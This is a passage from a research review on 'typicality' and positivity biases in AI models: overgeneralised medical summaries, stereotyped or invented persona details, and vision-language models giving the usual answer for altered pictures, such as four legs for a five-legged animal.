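Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, list false reassurance among possible errors, such as when a summary calls an ambiguous drop in heart rate variability "completely normal". They had three models write 4,500 summaries of simulated menstrual-health records, and found that explicit instructions helped to preserve uncertainty but made the summaries harder to read. Another model rated how reassuring or alarming each summary sounded, but the rating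 doesn't depend on the patient's record, so it can't distinguish false reassurance from reassurance that the record justifies.

### From one trial to patients in general

A medical trial tests a particular dose on particular people for a limited time, and careful researchers report the results in the past tense. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined whether language models keep these limits. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

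Researchers looked for three changes in language models' summaries of medical research. A model can drop the reference to a specific group or number, which produces a generic, a statement about a whole category such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". It can change the past tense to the present. For example, a finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became a claim that it "does not" increase them. It can also turn a description into advice. One abstract said that its results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for people with heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary said that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

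In another example, researchers found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The drug had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

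Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion and 80 did not. The published counts show how often each model broadened a narrow abstract and how often it narrowed a general one. "Accuracy prompt" means the researchers told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Narrow made general | General made narrow | Narrow made general, accuracy prompt | General made narrow, accuracy prompt |
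| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 10% | 91% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 15% | 76% | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 15% | 84% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 33% | 25% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 10% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o were clearly biased toward general claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened and narrowed abstracts at similar rates, which looks more like random error than bias, though the figures for general abstracts come from only 20 texts. All these models are now well over a year old.

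The paper's larger figures are easy to misread because they are odds ratios. Peters and Chin-Yee describe Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain general conclusions. With the simple prompt, 89 summaries of medical abstracts contained such conclusions, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves, or about four and a half times as many.

Across the models, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a general conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant. A simpler explanation might be that the prompt produced longer summaries, which had more chances to include a general claim. One such claim was enough for a summary to count as general. The instructions that Du and Ayadi tested did help, perhaps because they specified what to preserve instead of just asking for accuracy. The studies used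 different models and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Unlike the studies of Amazon reviews and public deliberation, this one included human summaries. They came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other experts, and covered the same 100 articles. The human summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the human experts. If 30 per cent of the human summaries had contained one, for example, about 68 per cent of the models' summaries would have. The comparison shows that brevity alone doesn't force a writer to generalise. But the comparison didn't include Claude, which had done best on the abstracts, and a university press office might have been less careful than the medical experts.

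Overgeneralising a trial's result by dropping a dose or a time limit makes the trial look more typical, because it removes details that distinguish it from other trials of the same drug. But the general claim isn't always closer to what people expect. A shift toward the expected would weaken a surprising result, whereas generalising the result makes it stronger, as happened with the finding about coffee.

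The evidence for a positivity shift is weaker. "Effective and safe" is more favourable than a list of limited results. In another trial, patients taking aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots than those taking enoxaparin, and Llama 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective". That is compatible with the finding, but it shifts the emphasis from aspirin's failure to enoxaparin's success. Models also generalised unfavourable results. When an experiment found that disinformation had harmed its participants' beliefs about climate change, ChatGPT-4 wrote that such disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs". Peters and Chin-Yee didn't compare how often models generalised favourable and unfavourable results.

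A language model that reads only a study's abstract can summarize it faithfully and still overstate the findings, because the abstract may leave out caution expressed elsewhere in the article. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of research articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

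### How people and models read general claims

People often use the present tense, as in "the study finds", without meaning anything universal by it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether the wording matters to readers. They showed 18 findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, and collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to do something with it.

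Wording had a modest effect on how widely readers thought a finding applied. On a five-point scale, the past tense lowered their ratings by 0.36 points compared with a generic statement, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. Past-tense findings also seemed very slightly more credible than generic ones, which suggests that summaries can keep the past tense without losing readers' trust.

Readers also differed in how they took the same generic. The table shows how each group's ratings compared with those of laypeople.

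| Group | How widely the finding applies | Credibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A biomedical researcher who writes "the treatment reduces pain" may mean something narrower than the public understands. A model that turns a past-tense result into a generic statement like this one widens the gap, because it gives lay readers the wording they interpret most broadly.

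Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a moderately large treatment effect. Only 6 per cent of people chose the generic claim with no qualifier, "XYZ is an effective treatment", and 64 per cent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52 per cent of the time, often giving as its reason that the wording was direct and easy for non-experts to use. It seems to frame findings as confident claims by default.

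DeepSeek-V3.1, however, chose "This study suggests" 56 per cent of the time, although an earlier DeepSeek model had often broadened the conclusions of medical abstracts. That comparison involves two different versions, but Du and colleagues found a similar mismatch within a single model. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a finding was, it chose the correct level out of five 78 per cent of the time. When it rewrote documents for patients without special instructions, it preserved the level of certainty for only 39 per cent of the findings it kept. A model's ability to recognise a qualification, or its stated preference for one, is therefore a poor guide to whether its summaries will include it.

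## Descriptions of people built from a few facts

In the life story example, the speaker had mentioned a brother's death, and models left it out. Models also write about people from only a few facts, so most of the description has to come from generic knowledge. Designers and market researchers, for example, use models to produce *personas*, which are descriptions of invented people who represent a type of customer or voter. A chatbot that remembers its users also works from few facts when it writes a dating profile based on three earlier remarks.

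Such a model can go wrong in two ways. Derek Park, an invented user from one of the studies below, mentions that one of his pupils has learned to tie their shoes, that he has knitted his girlfriend a scarf and that he has just lifted 500 pounds. If a model writes that he listens to folk music, it *fills a gap*. The guess is wrong, since he likes death metal and classical piano, but nothing he said rules it out. If a model writes that he prefers light exercise, it *overrides a fact*. Only the override is a typicality shift in the strict sense, because when a model fills a gap, there is no stated fact for the description to depart from. In the weighted average described earlier, a missing fact has zero weight, so the answer depends entirely on the typical case.

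### More detail and a sunnier tone

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how personas change as a model writes more of them. They used four levels of detail:

- *Meta* personas contain only facts such as age, sex, race and state, which come from US census data without any language model.
- For *objective tabular* personas, a model adds items such as income and occupation from fixed lists.
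- For *subjective tabular* personas, it also adds items in its own words, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences.
- *Descriptive* personas are free-form portraits that a model writes from the census facts.

The team generated about a million personas with six open models. TextBlob, a program that scores sentiment, rated personas as more positive when a model had written more of their content. In the descriptive personas for Florida, frequent words included "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and words for hardship or bad experiences were missing.

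This is weaker evidence of a positivity shift than it looks. A line of census data contains no emotional words, so even a realistic portrait could score higher. The missing words were absent from a word cloud, which shows only the most common words. Nearly everyone has a family, but hardships such as debt or asthma vary from person to person, so the portraits could mention hardship often without any single word for it being common enough to appear. A comparison with real people is more informative. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that personas' answers contained more words like "harmony" and "support" than real people's answers, and fewer like "violence" and "corruption".

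Li and colleagues also had models answer survey questions as the personas would. In simulated US presidential elections, the meta personas came closest to the real results, and the vote moved left as the models wrote more of the persona. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted for them, the Democrats eventually won every state in the simulated 2024 election. One model, Yi-34B, leaned right instead. Li and colleagues suggest that the positive, emotional portraits skewed the answers. A simpler explanation may be that the subjective personas include a political affiliation, so a model that makes too many of them Democrats would also produce too many Democratic votes.

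Readers notice how positive model-written personas are. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked ten specialists in human-computer interaction to write one persona each, and had GPT-4o write ten more. They then showed 54 laypeople all 20 personas without revealing who or what had written each one. The readers rated GPT-4o's personas as much more positive and somewhat more stereotypical, but about equally believable and likeable. They could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, and many gave excessive positivity as a reason. One reader called a GPT-4o persona "too perfect" and contrasted it with an earlier persona of a gardener with a back problem.

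All the people GPT-4o invented were between 27 and 50 and had white-collar jobs, while the specialists' ranged from 10 to 72 and included retirees and an unemployed person. One specialist invented Henriette, a 72-year-old former secretary whose smartphone has been in a drawer for three years. GPT-4o invented Jane Doe, a 28-year-old digital marketer who spends her free time reading about industry trends.

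The specialists' personas aren't a fair sample of the population either. Their average age was 51, and half of the writers had never made a persona before. So the study shows that GPT-4o wrote more cheerful personas than these ten writers did, but not that its personas were more cheerful than the real population. The prompt also gave GPT-4o no information about anyone, so it had to invent every detail.

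### How much models invent about their users

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often models make claims about users that the evidence doesn't support. The study used 150 invented users, 72 of them generated by a language model. Fifty of the 150 fit common expectations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another 50 defied them, as Derek Park does, and the remaining 50 were neutral. Each user had a profile of 15 attributes, but the models saw only three remarks. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, performed six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's home.

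A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four classes. A claim could repeat what the user had said, follow from it by one step of common sense, rest on a stereotype, or have no basis at all. The main measure is

unsupported share = (stereotyped claims + invented claims) / all claims

One user is a software engineer who goes rock climbing and has a cat. A model that gives him a "modern and functional" apartment is stereotyping him, and if it writes that he wants to meet someone who shares his passion for adventure, it is making that up.

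On average, 41.6 per cent of claims were unsupported, ranging from 35.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Inventions (31.1 per cent of claims) were about three times as common as stereotypes (10.5 per cent). The unsupported share was 57.8 per cent for descriptions of the user's home and 27 per cent for birthday presents, where a model can draw on hobbies the user has mentioned.

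These figures include unsupported claims that happen to be true. They also include some unavoidable guesses, since the prompt asked what the model *thought* a stranger's home looked like and gave it only remarks about climbing and a cat. When a model had to recommend a weekend itinerary, its assumption that the user was planning a trip also counted as an invention.

When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer from the three remarks, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the answers incorrect. The models did much better on this direct question than in the task itself, like the model that recognised doctors' uncertainty but dropped it when rewriting their notes.

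In all 12 models, the unsupported share was lowest for users who defied expectations, such as Derek Park.

| Users | Stereotyped | Invented | Total unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit expectations | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Defied expectations | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

The models never saw the full profiles, so the difference probably comes from the three remarks. A teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds gives a writer plenty of material and doesn't fit any one stereotype.

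However, the models may still have made more *mistakes* about counter-stereotypical people. Suppose that two-thirds of the unsupported claims are true for users who fit expectations, but only one-third for users who defy them. About 15 per cent of all claims would then be false for the first group and 25 per cent for the second. The judge compared the claims with the full profiles, but Sun and colleagues don't report the number of false claims for each group, so we can't tell from their study whether the models made more mistakes about counter-stereotypical people.

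### Is a typical guess reasonable?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using general knowledge to fill gaps is "not unreasonable", although they object to applying group statistics to individuals. For a single description, the typical guess is the most likely to be right. If a model is given only a person's occupation, and 80 per cent of the people in that occupation are women, always writing "she" will be right 80 per cent of the time. Choosing the pronoun at random in proportion to the real shares would be right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

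The rule works badly for a large set of descriptions, because 1,000 personas would include no men when there should be 200. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found almost exactly this in *Generating the Modal Worker*. They asked four models for more than 1.5 million profiles, one at a time, specifying only one of 41 occupations in the United States. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium gave every person the same gender, while the most common gender made up 99 per cent of GPT-4's profiles and 89 per cent of Gemini 2.5's. All four models also overstated the share of housekeepers who are Hispanic, by about 48 percentage points.

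The models' guesses weren't always typical, either, so they can't all be defended as the most probable ones. In 16 per cent of the combinations of model and occupation, most of the invented workers had the gender that is less common in the real workforce. About 23 per cent of American chefs are women, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85 per cent of software developers women, compared with 20 per cent in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that efforts to make the models' output more diverse overcorrected.

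Even a single persona contains many guesses, and the combination can be unrealistic even when each guess is sensible. Suppose there are 20 kinds of serious trouble, such as debt, divorce and chronic illness, and each independently affects one person in ten. Leaving out any particular trouble is right nine times out of ten, but only 12 per cent of people (0.9²⁰) have none of the 20. A model that always chose the more probable option would leave all 20 out of every persona. Typical guesses can therefore make personas too positive even if the model has no bias towards good news, and this may be part of what Lazik and colleagues' readers noticed.

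Preference training is probably another reason. *Persona Generators* (2026), which proposes a method for covering the full range of people instead of average ones, notes that this training typically suppresses hostile or antisocial personas.

The defence also depends on the model having little information. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model real people's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict the same people's answers in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy by dividing the average error by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, which has a length of 6, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation between predicted and actual answers measures how well the model predicts who will give higher answers than others.

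| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record made the predictions no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, and only slightly more accurate than no facts at all. It improved the correlation, but only a little. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists this as a known failure of such models, in which predictions shrink toward the answers the model would give by default. Alternatively, the old answers may reveal little about the new ones. Either way, the model still had to fill in answers it had not been given.

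### When models override what they know

The evidence that models override stated facts is more limited. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (*Reading Between the Prompts*, 2025) tested for this with simulated users who first state their age, gender, race or social class and then mention interests that people associate with a different group. For example, a man might ask about clothing design. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple program that uses a model's internal numbers to identify which group the model assigns to the user.

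The three models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly retained what users had told them, and stereotypes had less effect than when users had stated nothing. But for some groups, including non-binary and white users, the probe on Gemma 2 detected the stereotyped group 56 to 74 per cent of the time and the stated group only 24 to 39 per cent. Llama 3.1 assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time.

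The models' answers showed much less of this. When users asked directly about their own gender or race, the models generally didn't name the stereotyped group. The researchers also asked indirect questions, such as which books or films represent people from the user's background. Only Gemma consistently named the stereotyped group more often in reply, and only for gender, where the increase was 7.8 to 26.3 per cent of answers. Adjusting the models' internal numbers toward the stated group largely corrected the problem.

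Extreme personality traits provide clearer evidence that models tone down the information they are given. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) took 826 sets of personality questionnaire answers that GPT-4o had produced in an earlier study and changed them to give the highest possible score, 6, on either neuroticism or psychoticism (a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour). Five models wrote a persona from each set and then answered the questionnaire again as that persona. A persona that matched the changed answers would also score 6 on that trait.

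| Model | Neuroticism | Psychoticism | Slope for psychoticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.00 | 5.51 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 5.96 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.91 | 4.50 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.05 | 3.12 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.94 | 2.75 | 0.27 |

The slope is the rise in the personas' average score divided by the rise in the score that the models received, which went from 0.85 in the original answers to 6. A slope of 1 is again faithful.

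Random errors could explain some of the drop, because at the top of a scale they can only lower the score. But they should have affected both traits, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B reproduced extreme neuroticism almost perfectly. Amidei and colleagues conclude that models tend to soften such extremes. Models may do this by leaving an unpleasant answer out of the description and then giving a milder one when they reach that question again.

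The questionnaire contains nothing about gender, so the models had to guess it. When Amidei and colleagues raised psychoticism to the maximum, the share of non-binary personas rose from 29 to 89 per cent for GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no studies that link the trait to being non-binary or LGBTQ+. Llama-3.1-70B made 94 per cent of its personas men. These guesses are stereotypes about unusual people, and for GPT-4o and Claude they made the personas less typical.

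A guess can also become an override later, if a model stores it and then learns something that doesn't fit. In a small pilot with two personas, Sun and colleagues had models update a written memory of the user over eight rounds of conversation and told them to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in the seventh. The visit doesn't directly contradict the guess, since people who live in one city can visit another, but the researchers found no case of any model withdrawing a guess because of something the user said later. By the last round, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes per user.

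## Pictures with one unusual feature

If a model is asked how many legs a dog has in a picture of a five-legged dog, the right answer is five and the typical answer is four. Anyone can count the legs, so researchers can sort every answer into right, typical, or wrong in some other way. They don't have to decide which details a summary could reasonably leave out, or judge a guess that nothing in the input contradicts, such as the guess that Derek Park listens to folk music.

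The models in these tests are *vision language models*, which take pictures as well as text. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the question to write an answer. Researchers take an ordinary picture, change one feature and ask about it. A model that relies on generic knowledge instead of the picture will still give the answer that fit the original.

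### One leg too many

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, created the best-known set of such pictures, VLMBias, which contains 1,392 images of seven kinds. Image generators produced the pictures of animals and logos, and people rejected the unclear ones. The generators had a similar bias. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four.

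Earlier tests often put a misleading statement in the question, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording. Vo and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." To check that the models recognised the subjects, they also showed them 66 unmodified pictures. All five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about those pictures correctly.

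The table shows their average results on the test pictures. The last column gives the *bias rate*, the share of answers that match the expected typical answer when that answer is wrong.

| Kind of picture | Example of a change | Correct | Bias rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | A puma with five legs | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | An Adidas shoe with four stripes | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe too many | 9.25% | 88.92% |
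| Chess pieces | One piece missing | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One extra row | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The models answered correctly for 1.01 per cent of the birds with a third leg and 2.50 per cent of the mammals with a fifth leg. GPT-4.1 gave most of these correct answers. The other four models got no birds right and fewer than one mammal in 200.

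People do much better when they have time to look, though they show some of the same bias when they only glance. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 50 per cent of the time and gave the typical number 34 per cent of the time. At 2 seconds, they were correct 94 per cent of the time and gave the typical number 5 per cent of the time.

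The optical illusions make the average accuracy misleadingly high. Their questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and half of the pictures are unaltered illusions for which the well-known answer is right. Without the illusions, the average accuracy is 11.4 per cent. On average, the models gave the well-known answer for 78 per cent of the unaltered illusions and 76 per cent of the altered ones, so altering the picture barely changed how often they gave it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception, answering correctly for 66 per cent of the altered illusions and only 43 per cent of the originals.

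Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so a model can't have learned the right pattern beforehand. The "typical" answer is the number of shapes one would expect from the surrounding cells, and 56 per cent of the wrong answers matched it. A model can therefore infer what is typical from the rest of a picture as well as from its training.

### Recall or poor counting?

A model could fail these tests because it relies on generic knowledge or because it counts badly. The bias rate helps separate these explanations, since a model that merely counts badly should give a variety of wrong numbers.

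The pictures in *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) suit this comparison better. The 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures cover 379 subjects, including a rabbit with four ears and a giraffe with five heads. Most of the counts are small, which makes counting easier. Each main question offers four possible numbers. On average, 16 models chose the right number for 49.5 per cent of the edited pictures, the typical number for 39.1 per cent and another number for 11.4 per cent. The typical number made up 77 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with the third expected if the models had picked at random among the three wrong numbers.

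A simple model of the two causes gives a rough estimate of how often recall is to blame. Suppose that a model recalls the typical number for a share r of the pictures and counts in the rest. When it counts, it is right with probability c, and a share e of its miscounts happen to land on the typical number. Then

accuracy = (1 − r) × c

bias rate = r + (1 − r) × (1 − c) × e

If miscounts are random, e is one third. The other errors, 11.4 per cent of answers, are then two thirds of all miscounts, so miscounts make up 17.1 per cent of answers. The remaining 5.7 points are miscounts that match the typical answer by chance. This makes r 33.4 per cent and c about 74 per cent.

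But the result depends heavily on e, which nobody has measured. Many edits change the number by only one, and a model that overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog will answer "four" even without using any knowledge of dogs. If 70 per cent of miscounts matched the typical number, r would be only 12.5 per cent. The problem is worse for the VLMBias animals, which all have one extra leg. Missing one leg and recalling the species' usual number of legs produce the same answer, and the bias rate includes both.

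A model can score perfectly on unmodified pictures by recognising the animal rather than counting its legs, so it is more useful to have models count things that have no typical number. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with circles in simple drawings in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Qwen3-VL 32B counted the circles correctly 94 per cent of the time, but it gave the right number of legs for only 4 per cent of the animals whose legs had been added or removed. Circles are easier to see than legs, which can overlap, but that seems unlikely to explain the entire gap.

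Vo and colleagues also trained a probe, like the one that identified users' stated or stereotyped groups, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the output of the vision encoder in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The probe was right 95 per cent of the time, but the full model answered "four" for 99 per cent of the five-legged mammals. At least in this small model, the vision encoder's output usually contained enough information to detect the extra leg, so most of the full model's errors can't be explained by the encoder missing it.

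A model can have a low bias rate and still describe pictures inaccurately. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini two examples and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate fell from 97 to 13 per cent, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8.3 per cent. Most of its answers were now wrong in a different way. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy along with the bias rate.

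### How newer models perform

All five models in the original VLMBias results are now old. In a later addition to the study, GPT-5 was right 30.7 per cent of the time, with a bias rate of 57.4 per cent. It was right on about 85 per cent of the chess positions but still only 5 per cent of the animals. Grok-4 was right 17.7 per cent of the time, no better than the older models, although its bias rate was lower, at 54.3 per cent.

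The revised version of *CounterCount*, which first appeared in May 2026, tests the most recent models in any of these studies. Claude Sonnet 5 answered correctly for 96.9 per cent of the ordinary pictures, the best score of all 16 models, but for only 47.5 per cent of the edited ones. Two much smaller open models did better on the edited pictures, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored lower than these two on the edited pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these tests, so the scores may understate how well the models do in normal use.

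These scores are much higher than the 17 per cent of 2025, but they don't show that models have improved by that much. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a giraffe with five heads is more conspicuous than a puma with a fifth leg. Wang and colleagues' leg-counting pictures allow a closer comparison because they are based on the VLMBias animals. Gemma-4 31B and Qwen3-VL 32B still did poorly at counting an unexpected number of legs, with correct answers for about 21 per cent and 4 per cent of the altered animals respectively.

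*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which tests more than counting. Its edited pictures include objects with an expected part missing, altered fashion logos and everyday objects in the wrong colour. It also has brain scans in which the tumour comes from one type of MRI image and the surrounding tissue from another. The table gives each model's results, averaged over the five kinds of picture. The last two columns show the change in accuracy on the edited pictures, in percentage points, when the model also saw the original picture or an enlarged view of the relevant area.

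| Model | Ordinary, correct | Edited, correct | Edited, bias rate | With original | With enlarged view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +7.8 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +0.7 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | +10.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | +9.5 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | +4.4 | +0.5 |
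| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | +4.0 | −8.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | −8.0 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | +11.4 | −0.7 |

The prompts in PriVE-Bench include a reminder of what is usual before the question about the picture, which makes the typical answer more likely. Wang and colleagues found that adding a similar reminder, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs from 33.0 to 28.9 per cent across ordinary and altered animals. If the effect in PriVE-Bench is about as large, the reminder explains only a small part of the bias rates in the table.

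For everyday objects, GPT-5 was right more often about the edited pictures (85 per cent) than the ordinary ones (73 per cent), which the averages don't show. Perhaps the reminder made it more likely to give unusual answers, even for ordinary pictures. Whatever the reason, the difference between the first two columns doesn't measure only reliance on generic knowledge, and the bias rate is more informative.

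It is not clear whether larger models are more biased. Vo and colleagues found that larger models were more biased in two families of open models. For example, the bias rate was 53 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 68 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter version. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models were less biased in every open family they compared except Gemma-3. The two studies used different pictures and different models, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

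None of these studies includes the strongest models available in late 2026. The results support the claim that recent models still often give the typical answer, but they don't show how often the best current ones do.

### Hiding what is familiar

If a model answers "four" because it recognises a puma, then making the puma harder to recognise should improve its accuracy. Vo and colleagues tested this by removing the backgrounds. They kept only the relevant object in photographs, and redrew flags and boards to look less like the familiar originals. Average accuracy rose from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent.

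The bias rate fell by about twice as much, from 75.70 to 35.12 per cent, while other wrong answers rose from about 7 to 27 per cent of the total. So about half of the lost typical answers were replaced by correct ones, and the rest by different mistakes. This suggests that the familiar context had been hiding some poor counting. A close-up also makes the object easier to see, so removing the context may not explain all of the gain in accuracy.

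Alzahrani and colleagues avoided that second problem by keeping the picture the same size and blurring everything except the ears or legs. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8. An unblurred leg or feather can still reveal what the animal is, so blurring may be too weak a test.

In a third method, Wang and colleagues identified the parts of the model's internal representation that corresponded to, for example, "peacock", and prevented the model from using them when it wrote its answer. This raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs from 32 to 46 per cent, while hiding the same amount of the picture at random lowered it to 28 per cent. The result is the best evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the errors, because the legs were no larger or sharper than before.

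Showing the model where to look is less reliable. The enlarged views in PriVE-Bench helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly made the open models perform worse. Sun and colleagues also chose the right area in advance, whereas in ordinary use a model would first have to detect that the area needed enlarging.

Seven of the eight models did better when they also saw the original picture. Seeing it raised average accuracy by 8 to 13 points for four of the five kinds of picture, including counting, but lowered it by 17 points for objects with a missing part. The original may have drawn the models' attention to the part that was supposed to be there.

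### Reasoning, tools and warnings

Vo and colleagues compared the accuracy of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 with how much text the models generated while reasoning. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of about 40 per cent, then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so the longest reasoning mostly replaced typical answers with other wrong ones.

The decline doesn't prove that long reasoning reduces accuracy, because the length of reasoning was left to the models, and they may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them. *CounterCount* makes a fairer comparison by switching reasoning on or off for the same pictures. For four open models, switching it on raised accuracy by 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from reasoning.

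Tools also gave limited help. When o4-mini could write programs to crop and enlarge pictures, its accuracy rose only from 23.2 to 25.1 per cent, partly because it used these tools for just 30 per cent of the questions. It answered 52 per cent of those correctly, but it chose which questions to use tools for, so they might not help as much with the rest. Results varied by subject. For animals, o4-mini used tools for 40 per cent of the questions and answered only 8 per cent of those correctly.

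Models that can mark the position of each object counted animals' legs much more accurately. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, was right 74 per cent of the time when it listed the position of every leg and a program counted the list. The largest Molmo model was right 90 per cent of the time when it pointed to the legs, but it often didn't point to them. Telling the five original models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

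Warnings also had a small effect. Telling models to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on the picture raised average accuracy on VLMBias by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. In *CounterCount*, models did 4.3 points better when warned that some images were altered and the counts might be unrealistic.

### Showing the model examples

Researchers can also put several pictures in the prompt, each with a question and the correct answer, before the picture they want to test. This is called *in-context learning*, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. Vo and colleagues tried it with two examples, an animal with four legs and one with five. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals rose from 10 to 25 per cent, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. Some of o4-mini's answers included doubts about whether the examples were correct.

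Wang and colleagues argue that two examples were too few and too similar. In their October 2026 study, they gave models up to 32 examples, balanced across different answers and between ordinary and altered pictures. Besides counting, the questions covered colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. The table shows accuracy across all five subjects for a mixture of 650 ordinary and 510 altered pictures.

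| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |
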